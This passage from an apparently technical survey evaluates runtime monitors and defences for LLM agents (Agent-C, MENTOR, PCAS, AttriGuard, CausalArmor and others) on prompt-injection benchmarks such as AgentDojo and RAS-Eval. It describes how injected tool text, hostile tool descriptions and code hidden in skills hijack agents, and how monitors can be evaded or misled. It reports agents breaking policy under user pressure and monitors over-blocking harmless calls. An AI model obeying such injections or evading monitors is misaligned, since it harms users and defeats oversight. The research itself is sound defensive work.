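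3. A solver, a program that determines whether a set of formulas can all be true together, searches for some continuation of the trace that would satisfy every rule.
4. If such a continuation exists, the tool runs. Otherwise Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another.

Agent-C has to consider continuations because of the "after" rules. An agent that has just opened a file should not be blocked because it hasn't closed it yet. When the agent tries to finish, Agent-C adds an end marker to the trace and runs the solver again. If a duty is still unmet, the session ends with an error. Agent-C can detect the omission this way, but it cannot make the agent carry out the duty.

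How Agent-C gets a new call depends on the model. With an open-weight model, which runs on the operator's own computers, it can go back to the tool's name or a single argument and regenerate from there. Commercial providers do not expose enough of the generation process for this, so Agent-C must prompt the model again from the start. On Qwen3-8B, regenerating only part of the call used up to 40% fewer input tokens and 54% fewer output tokens than prompting again. If the model runs out of attempts, Agent-C records an error message that the model sees on its next turn.

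Kamath and colleagues prove that if the trace follows the rules, it will still follow them after any call Agent-C allows. They tested the system on τ-bench, a benchmark of retail and airline customer service, and added 34 tasks in which the user tries to get something the policy forbids. In one, the customer demands a refund to a PayPal account instead of the original credit card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to make this refund although its instructions prohibited it. With Agent-C, the model refused and passed the case to a person.

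Across all 199 tasks, Agent-C raised conformance with the policy from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. Newer models have superseded both models. The table gives the percentages without and with Agent-C, separately for ordinary and adversarial tasks.

| Model and domain | Conformance, ordinary tasks | Conformance, adversarial tasks | Utility, ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
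| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0 → 100 | 23.5 → 100 | 76.5 → 80.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0 → 100 | 47.1 → 100 | 42.0 → 43.5 |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9 → 100 | 70.6 → 100 | 71.0 → 73.6 |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3 → 100 | 78.4 → 100 | 38.0 → 42.8 |

In retail, Claude Sonnet 4.5 already followed the policy in most ordinary tasks, and the large gain came in tasks where users pushed against the policy. The attackers here are the users, who are trusted in most threat models for indirect prompt injection, so these results provide little evidence about hostile tool results. Utility, which counts only tasks that the agent completed without breaking a rule, rose slightly, which shows that the monitor did not hinder the agent's work.

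### AgentSpec and DynaGuard

Kamath and colleagues also compared Agent-C with two earlier monitors. AgentSpec enforces handwritten rules, each with a trigger, a condition and an action. DynaGuard is a language model that checks the agent's behaviour against a policy written in plain language. The table gives results for Qwen3-32B on ordinary retail tasks.

| Monitor | Conformance | Utility |
|---|---|---|
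| None | 37.7% | 25.5% |
| DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% |
| AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% |

DynaGuard doubled conformance but prevented the agent from doing most of its work. AgentSpec did better than DynaGuard on both conformance and utility, and its utility on the airline tasks was slightly higher than Agent-C's (38.7% versus 35.8%). Agent-C took 44% longer per ordinary task than an agent with no monitor, averaged over both domains.

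Anand and colleagues explain why such monitors reduce utility. The most common failure in their experiments was stalling, in which a monitor blocks a call without telling the agent what to do instead. AgentSpec blocked a forbidden business-class booking in 13 of 20 runs, and in five runs the agent never booked any flight. DynaGuard gives reasons for its blocks, but they can be wrong. In one run with the small model Gemma 4, it blocked 50 calls in a row, including harmless lookups, because it wrongly classified them all as needing the user's confirmation.

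### MENTOR: advising a permitted next step

MENTOR, released in October 2026, addresses stalling by suggesting a call that the rules allow. Anand and colleagues turn the LTL rules into a game between the agent, which chooses calls, and its environment, which determines their results. Before the agent runs, software marks two kinds of call at each point in the game: unsafe calls, which break a rule or make a later breach unavoidable, and progressing calls, which bring the agent closer to fulfilling an open duty. The agent may make any call that isn't unsafe, whether or not it makes progress.

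In the travel-booking example, an agent that tries to book a train before checking the distance from Toronto to Chicago gets back the rule it broke and the exact call to make first. If it later requests business class without an urgent reason, a solver looks for permitted arguments, and MENTOR suggests the same booking in economy. While a duty remains open, MENTOR also adds a reminder to the result of each permitted call.

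Some small models don't follow suggestions. For open-weight models, MENTOR can also change the model's next-token probabilities. It sets a token's probability to zero if the token can lead only to unsafe tool names, and raises the probability of tokens that lead to a progressing call. The increase grows each time the agent doesn't follow the suggestion. MENTOR still checks the finished call, because two arguments that are each acceptable can break a rule together.

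The main benchmark, MANTRA, has four domains and its own compliance evaluator. Anand and colleagues ran each task five times and counted it as a success only if all five runs succeeded. The table shows the percentage of tasks that met this standard for two commercial models, without and with MENTOR's written advice.

| Domain | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 62 → 77 | 64 → 72 |
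| Sneaky Sasquatch | 49 → 63 | 58 → 72 |
| Retail | 21 → 40 | 23 → 26 |
| Airline | 34 → 61 | 55 → 64 |

The standard errors are between 5 and 8 points, so some of the smaller gains could be due to chance, but all eight are in the same direction. Small open-weight models gained more. On a separate set of banking tasks, Llama 3.1 8B went from 0% to 76%. On MANTRA's operations tasks, Gemma 4 scored 51% with no monitor, 28% with DynaGuard, 62% with AgentSpec and 72% with MENTOR.

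These experiments measured whether agents followed procedures, not whether they withstood attacks. An operator who wants to use MENTOR for security should look closely at two of its parts. The first is the language model that reads free text returned by a tool and assigns it one of a few labels, such as "500 km or more". An attacker who controls the text may be able to get the wrong label assigned and so allow a route that the rules should have blocked. The short list of labels limits the damage but doesn't prevent it. The second is the solver, which can take suggested arguments from earlier tool results. If a rule accepts any address that a previous lookup returned, the solver may suggest an attacker's address, and the agent will receive it as advice from its monitor.

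MENTOR also enforces duties for only a limited time. In the MANTRA tests, after 25 tool calls it let the agent finish even if duties were still open. Some limit is needed, because an agent that cannot fulfil a duty would otherwise run forever.

### PCAS: deriving denials from a record of dependencies

A trace lists calls in order, but the order doesn't show which calls depended on which. This is a problem when several agents work at once. If a supervisor approves one agent's request for medical data, the approval can appear in the trace just before another agent's request, even though the two are unrelated.

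Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems*, replace the list with a graph. Their system, PCAS, which they have since renamed FORGE, records every message, tool call and result, and draws an arrow from each event to the later events that may depend on it. Its rules use Datalog, which derives new facts from known ones. In outline, a policy against leaking secrets looks like this, where `:-` means "if" and a comma means "and":

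```
Tainted(x) :- UntrustedInput(x).
Tainted(x) :- DependsOn(x, y), Tainted(y).
Deny(a)    :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

The second line refers to itself, so taint spreads along a chain of dependencies of any length. A similar pair of rules spreads the label for events that contain a secret. Suppose an agent reads a supplier's document, then a confidential file, and then proposes an email to an outsider. The email depends on both, so PCAS derives that it is tainted and contains a secret. Together these facts make PCAS deny the email, though neither fact alone would.

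PCAS holds each call until the graph includes everything the call depends on. It then evaluates the rules, and a denial overrides any permission. A blocked agent gets an explanation and can try something else. PCAS conservatively assumes that whatever a model writes depends on everything in the conversation it was given.

The graph solved the approval problem in a system of five agents that research drug side effects. The policy required each agent's session to be approved before the agent could read official drug labels. The agents made 40 unauthorised requests in 15 trials without PCAS and none with it. With PCAS, they still reached the correct answer in every trial, but the trials took longer because blocked agents had to obtain approval and retry.

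On τ²-bench, a later version of τ-bench, PCAS raised the average success rate of three leading models from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks. Most of the airline gain came from cases where PCAS blocked at least one call, which suggests that the agents used the explanations well. The typical check took less than a millisecond.

Palumbo and colleagues also used PCAS to enforce two policies on AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the agent. One policy copies FIDES and forbids consequential calls once the conversation contains untrusted text. The other checks, call by call, whether the user requested the action and whether its target comes from an acceptable source. Every configuration in the table also repeated the user's request to the model after each batch of tool results, which is itself a simple defence.

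| Added defence | Utility, no attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 14.1% |
| A model selects the permitted tools in advance | 73.4% | 3.1% |
| PCAS with the FIDES policy | 33.2% | 0.6% |
| PCAS with the call-by-call policy | 62.5% | 0.9% |

Enforcement is identical in the two PCAS rows, but one agent completed almost twice as many tasks as the other. The choice of rules affected utility much more than it affected the attack success rate. Under the call-by-call policy, the agent still failed about a quarter of the tasks it could otherwise complete.

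PCAS guarantees that a call the policy denies will not run, provided that it intercepts every relevant action and its record of events and dependencies is accurate. Code that opens its own network connection instead of using a monitored library bypasses this interception. Xiao and colleagues also point out that the policy language has no temporal operators, so a rule can require an earlier approval but not a later confirmation.

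### What perfect conformance means

Agent-C's 100% measures conformance to its written rules. The theorem behind it makes that result close to automatic when the finished trace is judged by the same rules that Agent-C enforced. The figure does not show that the rules express the policy, and two of Kamath and colleagues' examples suggest that rules can easily fail to do so.

The shop's policy allows refunds to the original payment method or to a gift card already in the customer's account. The printed rule accepts a refund if the payment method matches the original or if its identifier contains the text "gift_card", but it doesn't require the card to belong to the customer. Unless the refund tool checks this itself, the agent could send the money to somebody else's gift card without breaking the rule.

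The rule for looking up orders, by contrast, is too strict. The policy lets customers identify themselves by email, or by name and postcode. As printed, the rule accepts only email, so it would wrongly reject a customer who gives a name and postcode. Conformance would again be 100%, and only the utility figure might reveal the mistake.

Kamath and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write rules from the policy. Its rules differed from the handwritten ones mainly by including extra checks. With Qwen3-8B as the agent, both sets gave 100% conformance and 42.11% utility on the retail tasks. This is an encouraging sign that the model can write such rules, but it also shows that the scores may not reveal a difference between two sets of rules.

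Scoring by an independent evaluator is a harder test. MENTOR's scores come from the benchmarks' own evaluators and require five successes in a row, so its 40% on retail tasks doesn't show that it enforces rules less reliably than Agent-C. The score does show how much can still go wrong when a monitor works as intended. Independent evaluators can also have gaps. Anand and colleagues left SOP-Bench, another benchmark of written procedures, out of their main results because its evaluator ignores tool-call arguments and accepts some incorrect traces.

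Palumbo and colleagues note that a condition left out of the policy will not be enforced. The rules that Xiao and colleagues wrote for τ²-bench, for example, leave out every requirement that depends on facts in the customer-service database, so their checker cannot detect when an agent breaks one. A reviewer who sees a claim of perfect conformance should therefore ask who compared the rules with the written policy, and whether anyone graded the traces without using those rules.

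Rules about tool calls also cannot prevent some kinds of harm. When Xiao and colleagues replayed AgentDojo attacks against their own monitor, 82% of the attacks it missed involved no malicious call. The injected text had diverted the agent from its task or changed what it told the user. Similarly, once blocked calls no longer counted as successes, the attacks that still succeeded against PCAS affected only the agent's final answer, which PCAS did not check.

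## Telling a legitimate change of plan from an injected one

Suppose a user asks an agent to do everything on an online to-do list. The agent can't tell which tools it will need until it reads the list, where one item might be to book a dentist and another to pay a plumber. A plan fixed in advance can leave the choice of calls to whoever wrote the list, as CaMeL's plan did with a similar request. An agent that plans as it goes can also do the job, but it keeps changing its plan for good reasons, and a defence has to distinguish those changes from the ones an attacker planted.

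### How much the request leaves open

In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) manually sorted AgentDojo's user tasks into three categories by how much each request leaves to outside content.

| Category | Example | What outside content decides |
|---|---|---|
| Fully specified | Change my address to the one given here | Nothing |
| Parameter open | Pay the bill in this file | The amount and the payee |
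| Action open | Do all the tasks on the to-do list at this web address | Which tools the agent calls, and their arguments |

AutoDojo also generates attacks by revising the injected text over a few rounds. Its only feedback is how often earlier versions worked. The next table compares attack success rates for action-open tasks with those for the other two categories. "Fixed" means AgentDojo's standard attack and "adapted" means AutoDojo's.

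| Model and defence | Attack | Action open | Other categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, no defence | Fixed | 87.5% | 63.9% and 43.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no defence | Fixed | 83.3% | 54.6% and 36.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini, PIGuard filter | Adapted | 54.2% | 17.3% (fully specified) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, ProtectAI filter | Adapted | 20.8% | 6.3% and 3.9% |

PIGuard and ProtectAI are classifiers that check tool results for injected instructions. They have little to detect on an action-open task, because an attacker's item can look like any other item on the list.

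Three defences that restrict the agent's calls kept the rate at or below 11% in every category. Progent limits which tools the agent may use and updates the limits during the run. ROPE accepts a sensitive argument only if its value traces back to the user. DRIFT plans from the request, derives constraints on the calls and their data, and has a model judge any departure from the plan.

Ma and colleagues explain that on many action-open tasks, Progent and DRIFT permit only read-only tools. This blocks the payment to the attacker, and presumably the one to the plumber too. With no attack, DRIFT completed 18 percentage points fewer tasks than an undefended agent on GPT-4o-mini and 25 points fewer on Claude Haiku 4.5, while Progent and ROPE lost at most 7. These losses are averaged over all three categories, so the loss on to-do lists alone may be much larger.

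An attacker can also target DRIFT's judging model. Adapted attacks raised the success rate against DRIFT from 2.6% to 6.4% on GPT-4o-mini and from 3.9% to 9.0% on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### AgentDyn: tasks that require a change of plan

Few AgentDojo tasks force an agent to replan. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) counts 6 of 97, though the definition Costa and colleagues used gives a higher figure. Under either definition, a defence can score well on AgentDojo by holding the agent to its first plan.

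AgentDyn has 60 user tasks, all of which require replanning, split equally among shopping, GitHub and daily life. It combines them with 28 attacker goals to make 560 injection cases. Tasks take 7.1 steps on average and involve about three applications, compared with 3.5 steps and 1.4 applications in AgentDojo.

Each task also includes at least one helpful third-party instruction that the agent must follow to finish, much as a checkout page may ask a customer to log in first, so a defence that ignores every outside instruction fails. The attacker can write only where an outsider plausibly could, such as in a page's advertising banner but not its main text, so an instruction's location is a clue to whether the agent should follow it.

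The table gives results for GPT-4o, except for Meta SecAlign, which is a model in its own right.

| Defence | How it works | Utility, no attack | Utility, under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after each tool call | 63.3% | 56.1% | 31.2% |
| Spotlighting | Marks tool results as untrusted | 55.0% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
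| ProtectAI | Filters tool results | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| PIGuard | Filters tool results | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| PromptGuard 2 | Filters tool results | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| Tool Filter | Selects the permitted tools from the request | 8.3% | 4.9% | 4.2% |
| CaMeL | Fixes the whole plan in advance | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Progent | Updates tool permissions during the run | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
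| DRIFT | Plans first, then judges departures | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model to ignore injected instructions | 55.0% | 53.4% | 9.0% |

CaMeL had perfect security here, but it completed no tasks with any of the four models tested. Tool Filter removes tools that look unnecessary at the start but turn out to be essential, such as a mailbox when a shop emails a login code. Progent makes small permission mistakes that add up over a long task until almost every useful tool is blocked. PromptGuard 2 discards a whole tool result when it detects an injection, including the information the agent needed.

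DRIFT kept the most utility of the defences that held attacks to a few percent. With the three commercial models, agents using it completed 30% to 37% of tasks, compared with 52% to 60% for undefended agents. Meta SecAlign looks better still, but much of its utility may be unrelated to security, since its base model, Llama 3.3 70B, completed only 10% of these tasks. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) traced a similar gain on AgentDojo largely to better-formed tool calls.

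AgentDyn is better evidence about utility than about security. Li, Wen and colleagues focused on older models because newer ones have probably been trained on the standard attack, and they acknowledge that their attacks are weak against the latest models. They also told every agent to finish without asking the user for confirmation, because agents otherwise kept stopping to ask. This makes the tests easier to run, but it prevents agents from settling a doubtful change of plan in the most obvious way, by asking the user.

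### Comparing each call with a reference plan or forecast

PlanGuard has a separate planner that reads the user's request and the tool definitions but no tool results. Gong and Deng (2026), in *PlanGuard*, use its output as a reference set of calls, each with a tool and its arguments. The agent works in its usual loop, and PlanGuard handles each proposed call as follows:

- If the call exactly matches one in the reference set, it runs.
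- If its tool is not in the set, PlanGuard blocks it.
- If its tool is in the set but the arguments differ, a second model decides whether the difference is harmless.

The third rule matters because two models rarely write arguments identically. Adding the rule cut PlanGuard's false alarm rate on harmless cases from 27% to 1.0% in one half of its benchmark and from 38% to 3.3% in the other.

PlanGuard stopped every attack in InjecAgent, but Gong and Deng point out that this follows from the design, because the planner never receives the injected text. Its second rule is also Tool Filter's rule, so I expect it to block access to the mailbox when a shop emails a login code. PlanGuard also can't verify the payee when the user asks the agent to pay a bill in an email, because the reference planner has not read the email. The second model has to guess, based partly on the reasoning of an agent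 that may already have obeyed the attacker.

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *ActGuard*, forecast only one step ahead. With each call, the agent also names one to three tools it may need next. A call outside the forecast can still run, but it triggers a search for the text that prompted it. A small model hides each relevant passage $s$ in turn and computes

$$\Delta(s) = \frac{1}{|f|}\log\frac{P(f \mid H)}{P(f \mid H \setminus s)} - \frac{1}{|g|}\log\frac{P(g \mid H)}{P(g \mid H \setminus s)}$$

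where $f$ is the tool the agent chose, $g$ the likeliest tool in the forecast, $H$ the request and history, $H \setminus s$ the same with $s$ hidden, and $|f|$ and $|g|$ the lengths of the tools' names. A positive score means that the passage pushed the agent towards $f$ and away from $g$. ActGuard sends passages with positive scores to a verifier, another language model. If the verifier finds a passage malicious, ActGuard masks it and the agent chooses again.

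In the shopping example, the request for a login code would get a positive score because it caused the agent to open the mailbox. The score only identifies the passage that caused the action, so the verifier still has to recognise that the passage is harmless. On AgentDyn, about one in eight of the passages that the default verifier flagged as malicious were not (87.5% precision).

Short forecasts are more reliable than whole plans. Across three models, the one-step forecast was right 59% to 72% of the time without an attack, while a complete plan matched the run only 10% to 16% of the time and never matched it under attack. But the agent makes each forecast after reading earlier tool results, so an attacker may be able to influence the forecast too. Even when a call matches the forecast, ActGuard therefore searches earlier results for text resembling the call's arguments. Removing this search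 raised the attack success rate on the daily-life tasks from 3.0% to 24.5%.

VIGIL, from Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), derives constraints from the request instead of a list of calls. For a travel request, one constraint might allow payments to merchants only. VIGIL rewrites tool descriptions and results in neutral language, explores several possible next steps without running them, and commits to a path only if

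$$V = V_{\text{compliance}} \land V_{\text{entailment}}$$

is true. The first condition requires the path to respect the constraints, and the second requires it to be a necessary step towards the user's goal. A transfer to a private individual fails the first. If a path fails, the agent backs up and tries another, which lets it recover when a hostile tool returns a false error. Language models perform both checks, so VIGIL gives no guarantee like the ones for fixed plans.

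### Changing the text and observing the call again

AttriGuard repeats the agent's latest decision with altered tool results. A model rewrites the results to keep their facts but weaken their force as instructions, for example by turning direct address into third-person statements. The agent then chooses its next call again, with the same request and the same earlier calls. He and colleagues define the quantity they would ideally measure as

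$$CE(c) = \log p(c) - \log p_0(c)$$

where $p(c)$ is the probability of call $c$ with the original results, and $p_0(c)$ its probability when the results supply only information. Commercial models do not reveal these probabilities, so AttriGuard checks whether the call reappears. An identical call runs. If the tool is the same but the arguments differ, a judging model decides. If the tool doesn't reappear, AttriGuard blocks the call and returns a warning to the agent.

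CausalArmor checks only privileged calls, such as those that send messages or change files. Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, use a small model to measure how much each part $X$ of the context $C$ contributes to a call $Y$:

$$\bar\Delta_X = \frac{\log P(Y \mid C) - \log P(Y \mid C \setminus X)}{|Y|}$$

Here $|Y|$ is the length of the call. CausalArmor flags a tool result $S$ if

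$$\bar\Delta_S > \bar\Delta_U - \tau$$

where $U$ is the user's request and $\tau$ a margin that the operator sets. At the default of zero, it flags any result that influenced the call more than the request did. A model then removes instructions from the flagged result, CausalArmor deletes the agent's reasoning from that point on, and the agent chooses again.

The table gives one main test for each method. The benchmarks, models and attacks differ, so it does not rank them.

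| Method | Test | Attack success rate | Utility | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanGuard | InjecAgent, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 72.8% → 0% | False alarms in 1.49% of harmless cases | One planning call, plus a verifier call when arguments differ |
| ActGuard | AgentDyn, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 51.1% → 2.1% | 35.4% → 47.5%, under attack | 2.0 times as long |
| VIGIL | SIREN, Qwen3-max and Gemini 2.5 Pro | About 8–12% with VIGIL | More than double that of fixed-plan designs, under attack | Extra model calls to rewrite, explore and check |
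| AttriGuard | AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9% → 0% | 57.6% → 67.4%, no attack | 2.8 times as long |
| CausalArmor | DoomArena, Gemini 3 Pro | 88.9% → 3.7% | 73.6% → 71.0%, no attack | 1.4 times as long |

SIREN, Lin and colleagues' own benchmark, has 959 cases in which the attacker writes tool descriptions, results or error messages. DoomArena's attacker reads the conversation and adapts to it. In the ActGuard test, CaMeL again completed no tasks under attack, while DRIFT completed 19.1% and took more than twice as long as ActGuard.

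AttriGuard's attack success rate of zero excludes 62 of AgentDojo's 944 attack cases. In these cases, either the attack needed no tool call or the user had told the agent to follow whatever some editable content said, such as a to-do list. In the second situation, He and colleagues argue, an attacker only has to add an item to the list, which needs no injection. They still count cases of partial delegation. If the user says to email Alice when a web page is in English and Bob otherwise, the page's language may determine which of them gets the email, but AttriGuard should still stop an email to Carol.

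In a harder test on 61 cases, attackers who knew how AttriGuard worked succeeded 6.6% of the time with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 9.8% with Llama 3.3 70B. The goal of every successful attack was to make the agent visit a particular website. Visiting a page for more information is a plausible part of many tasks, so the agent still made the call after the rewriting.

### Influence and authority

AttriGuard and CausalArmor look for what influenced the agent to make a call, but the user cares about whether anyone with the authority to permit the call did so. In *Influence Is Not Authority* (August 2026), Ahad, Hossain and colleagues argue that evidence of influence does not settle whether a call was authorized.

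In their example, a user asks the agent to send money to Alice without giving her account number, so the agent looks it up with a banking tool. The payment has to depend on the tool's result, but the user still chose Alice. If hostile text in a tool result redirects the payment to Mallory, that result has also influenced the call, but without the user's permission. Strict noninterference, which forbids untrusted input from affecting protected choices, has trouble separating these cases because both payments depend on a tool result.

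Ahad and colleagues built 24 matched cases to separate influence from authority. They kept the user's permission, the call and its intended effect the same, and changed only whether one necessary value came from the user or from a legitimate tool. They computed a score like CausalArmor's with two models, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 12B. A lower score means more influence from tool results, which makes the call look more like an attack.

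| Measurement | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Cases that looked more like an attack when a tool supplied the value | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average change in the score | −1.18 | −1.01 |
| Average further change when the call was also unauthorised | −0.53 | −0.46 |
| Unauthorised calls caught at a threshold that flags no authorised call | 12 of 48 | 18 of 48 |

Unauthorised calls scored worse on average, so the score contains information about attacks. But a harmless change in where a value came from shifted the score about twice as much as the loss of permission did. To avoid all false alarms on these cases, an operator has to miss most of the unauthorised calls.

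This is a strong objection to using the score alone to decide whether a change of plan was injected. It applies less directly to CausalArmor as a whole, because CausalArmor responds to a flag by cleaning the tool result, and the payment can still go through if Alice's account number is left in place. The small loss of utility on DoomArena suggests that this often works. Ahad and colleagues also had to reconstruct the score from its published description because no code was available.

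In a test on the matched calls, AttriGuard's own software blocked 47.1% of authorised calls and 36.3% of unauthorised ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The judging model blocked a larger share of the unauthorised calls it received, but fewer of those calls reached it because 57.5% reappeared exactly in the replay and ran automatically, compared with 29.2% of authorised calls. The cases were built to be hard to tell apart, so these rates do not predict how often AttriGuard would err in ordinary use.

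AgentWatcher, a monitor that reasons about meaning, also made mistakes. It finds the text that influenced a call and applies written rules to that text. When the outside text agreed with the user, AgentWatcher flagged 4 of 24 authorised calls and 21 of 24 unauthorised ones. When the text contradicted the user, it flagged all 48 calls, so an attacker might be able to block a legitimate payment just by adding text that contradicts the user.

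Ahad and colleagues then ran AttriGuard on 14 complete tasks. When hostile text was present, AttriGuard reduced unauthorised outcomes from 24.3% of runs to 2.9%. Outcomes that users had authorised rose from 54.3% to 67.1%, although that increase could be due to chance. The researchers had predicted instead that hostile text would make AttriGuard prevent more of these authorised outcomes.

In 12 of the 13 runs where AttriGuard blocked an unauthorised call, the agent went on to do what the user wanted, but in all nine runs where it blocked an authorised call, the user did not get the intended outcome. The tested version also had a fault that let the next batch of calls run without the usual check after some blocks. This affected 18 of 168 privileged calls, two of which had the unauthorised effect. A local patch fixed the fault.

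He and colleagues anticipate part of the objection. They distinguish information from control, and their rewriting keeps facts such as an account number so a legitimate call can reappear. They also accept that their test detects less as the user delegates more to outside content, and that it cannot verify whether that content is authentic. For long tasks, they suggest asking the user about a flagged call instead of blocking it. Kim and colleagues likewise recommend confirmation for high-risk actions and advise against relying on CausalArmor alone.

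### What the user or operator must decide in advance

A to-do list item that says "pay the plumber £200" may be the user's own note or a stranger's addition, and the words are the same in both cases. No analysis of the text or its influence can supply the missing permission, so somebody has to give it beforehand. For the to-do list, the decisions might look like this:

- Who can edit the list. If only the user can, the operator can reasonably treat it as part of the request. If colleagues or customers can, the user has to say whose items count.
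- Which actions an item may trigger. The agent might be free to search, draft and add calendar entries, but have to ask before it pays anyone or deletes anything.
- Where important values may come from. "Pay Alice" could authorise the account number in the user's saved payees but not one in an email. A rule on the value's origin can then separate Alice's payment from Mallory's without measuring influence.
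- Which detours are acceptable. A shop's request for a login code might justify opening the mailbox to read that shop's latest message, but not forwarding it.
- What happens to a doubtful call. The agent can ask, skip the item or stop. An agent that runs overnight has nobody to ask, so the operator has to choose between an unpaid plumber in the morning and a payment that nobody approved.

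## Testing an agent's planning against hostile inputs

Once an operator has set limits on what outside text is allowed to change, someone has to test whether the agent keeps to them when an attacker writes the text. A test needs a legitimate task, a place where untrusted text enters, a goal for the attacker, and a check on the trace or the final state that determines whether the attacker reached that goal. For the plan to message Bob, the task is to tell him about the meeting, and the untrusted text enters through one post in the channel. If the attacker's goal is to get the channel's contents to an outsider, the check is whether the agent sent that outsider a message.

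The tester should also run the task with an ordinary post in place of the hostile one. If the agent can't message Bob even then, its failure to leak the channel is weak evidence of security, because it may just be unable to send messages.

### AgentDojo

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the benchmark used for many of the results so far, follows this pattern. It has four simulated environments in which the agent's calls change stored emails, bookings and balances. It pairs every user task with every attacker goal in the same environment.

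| Environment | Tools | User tasks | Attacker goals | Attack cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 74 | 97 | 27 | 629 |

Each user task comes with a list of tool calls that would solve it. Testers can use this list to place the hostile text in something the agent has to read, such as the bill it must pay. Otherwise many attacks would fail only because the agent never read the hostile text. After the run, ordinary code checks the agent's answer and compares the environment's state before and after. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because text that hijacks the agent might hijack the judge too.

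They report three measures:

- Utility without attack is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody has planted any text.
- Utility under attack is the share of attack cases in which the agent completes the user's task with no harmful side effects.
- Attack success rate is the share of attack cases in which the attacker's goal is met.

The last two figures need not add up to 100%, because hostile text can stop the agent from finishing its task without achieving the attacker's goal. The first two are not quite comparable, because banking supplies 16% of the user tasks but 23% of the attack cases. An agent that is unusually good at banking could therefore seem to improve under attack. A tester can avoid this by giving each task the same weight in both figures.

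AgentDojo has grown since 2024. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports over 900 attack cases. The US AI Safety Institute extended the benchmark for a joint exercise with its UK counterpart, according to the *AgentDojo* page in Inspect Evals, a UK government collection of AI tests. Li and colleagues, who built AgentDyn, describe AgentDojo as one of the most widely used benchmarks of agent security.

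AgentDojo is also nearly too easy to be useful as a fixed test. In 2024, no model solved more than 66% of its tasks, and attacks against the best agents succeeded in up to a quarter of cases. In this year's multi-CaMeL experiments, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without any defence. Debenedetti and colleagues expected something like this and designed AgentDojo so that testers could add new attacks, but many developers of defences still report results on the old ones.

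The tasks are also short, and few require the agent to change its plan. They therefore provide little evidence about how an agent handles detours, which AgentDyn tests, or text that it stores in one request and uses in another, which AgentDojo-MQ tests.

The standard test cases put the hostile text in tool results. Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, ran AgentDojo on 13 models with identical text in either a tool's result or its description. Gemini 3 Flash obeyed the attacker in 8.8% of cases when the text was in a result and 74.6% when it was in a description. For GPT-4.1, the rates were 54.9% and 6.8%. In 35 of the 78 possible pairs of models, the model that obeyed less often when the text was in a result obeyed more often when it was in a description, so a buyer who compared models on tool results alone could easily choose the one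 that was weaker against hostile descriptions. For most models, though, testing only results hid little risk, understating the higher of the two rates by a median of 1.4 percentage points.

### What each pass criterion detects

Suppose the hostile post gets the agent to send the channel's contents to an outsider and then delete the sent message. A final check of the stored messages would miss this, but a rule on the trace, such as $\mathbf{G}\,\neg\mathit{sendOutsider}$, is violated when the agent makes the call. A trace rule can also catch a forbidden call that only reads something, such as a payroll file, which a final check would miss because the call changes no state.

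A trace can also miss violations, because it records the call to a tool but not what the tool's code does. *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling under Long-Horizon Context Tasks* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a script that an agent runs while editing a document. The script secretly creates a directory, which a later cleanup step removes. The trace shows a harmless-looking call and the final state is clean, so neither reveals the violation.

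In the RAS-Eval benchmark, every criterion is an LTL formula over both the calls and the environment. While the agent works, software records each call and its result. It observes only the parts of the environment that the formulas mention, such as whether a certain file exists, because copying a whole file system after every call would be far too slow. It then works out when each proposition was true and passes this timeline to a model checker, which evaluates the formulas.

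RAS-Eval has 200 ordinary tasks, each needing 3 to 15 different tools, and 800 attack tasks. The attacks enter through tool results, tool descriptions, code in an installed skill (a package of instructions and scripts), or code inside a tool. Fu and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro in the OpenCode coding agent and scored the same runs three ways. The table gives the attack success rate, in percent, under each scoring method.

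| Where the attack enters | Calls, and state throughout | Calls, and final state | Calls only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool results | 90.0 | 89.5 | 90.0 |
| Tool descriptions | 90.5 | 89.5 | 91.0 |
| Code in a skill | 94.5 | 20.0 | 7.0 |
| Code inside a tool | 100.0 | 96.5 | 0.0 |
| All | 93.8 | 73.9 | 47.0 |

Checking only the tool calls gave the same security verdict as the full method in every case where the attack was text planted in tool results, but it revealed none of the attacks that used code hidden inside a tool. A good trace is therefore enough for a tester who cares only about indirect prompt injection, while one who installs other people's tools also has to monitor the environment.

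The success rates are high partly because a model revised each attack up to 18 times and Fu and colleagues kept the versions that worked best on three models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The rates are therefore better evidence about the scoring methods than about how often such attacks succeed in practice.

RAS-Eval also has a measure that combines security with usefulness:

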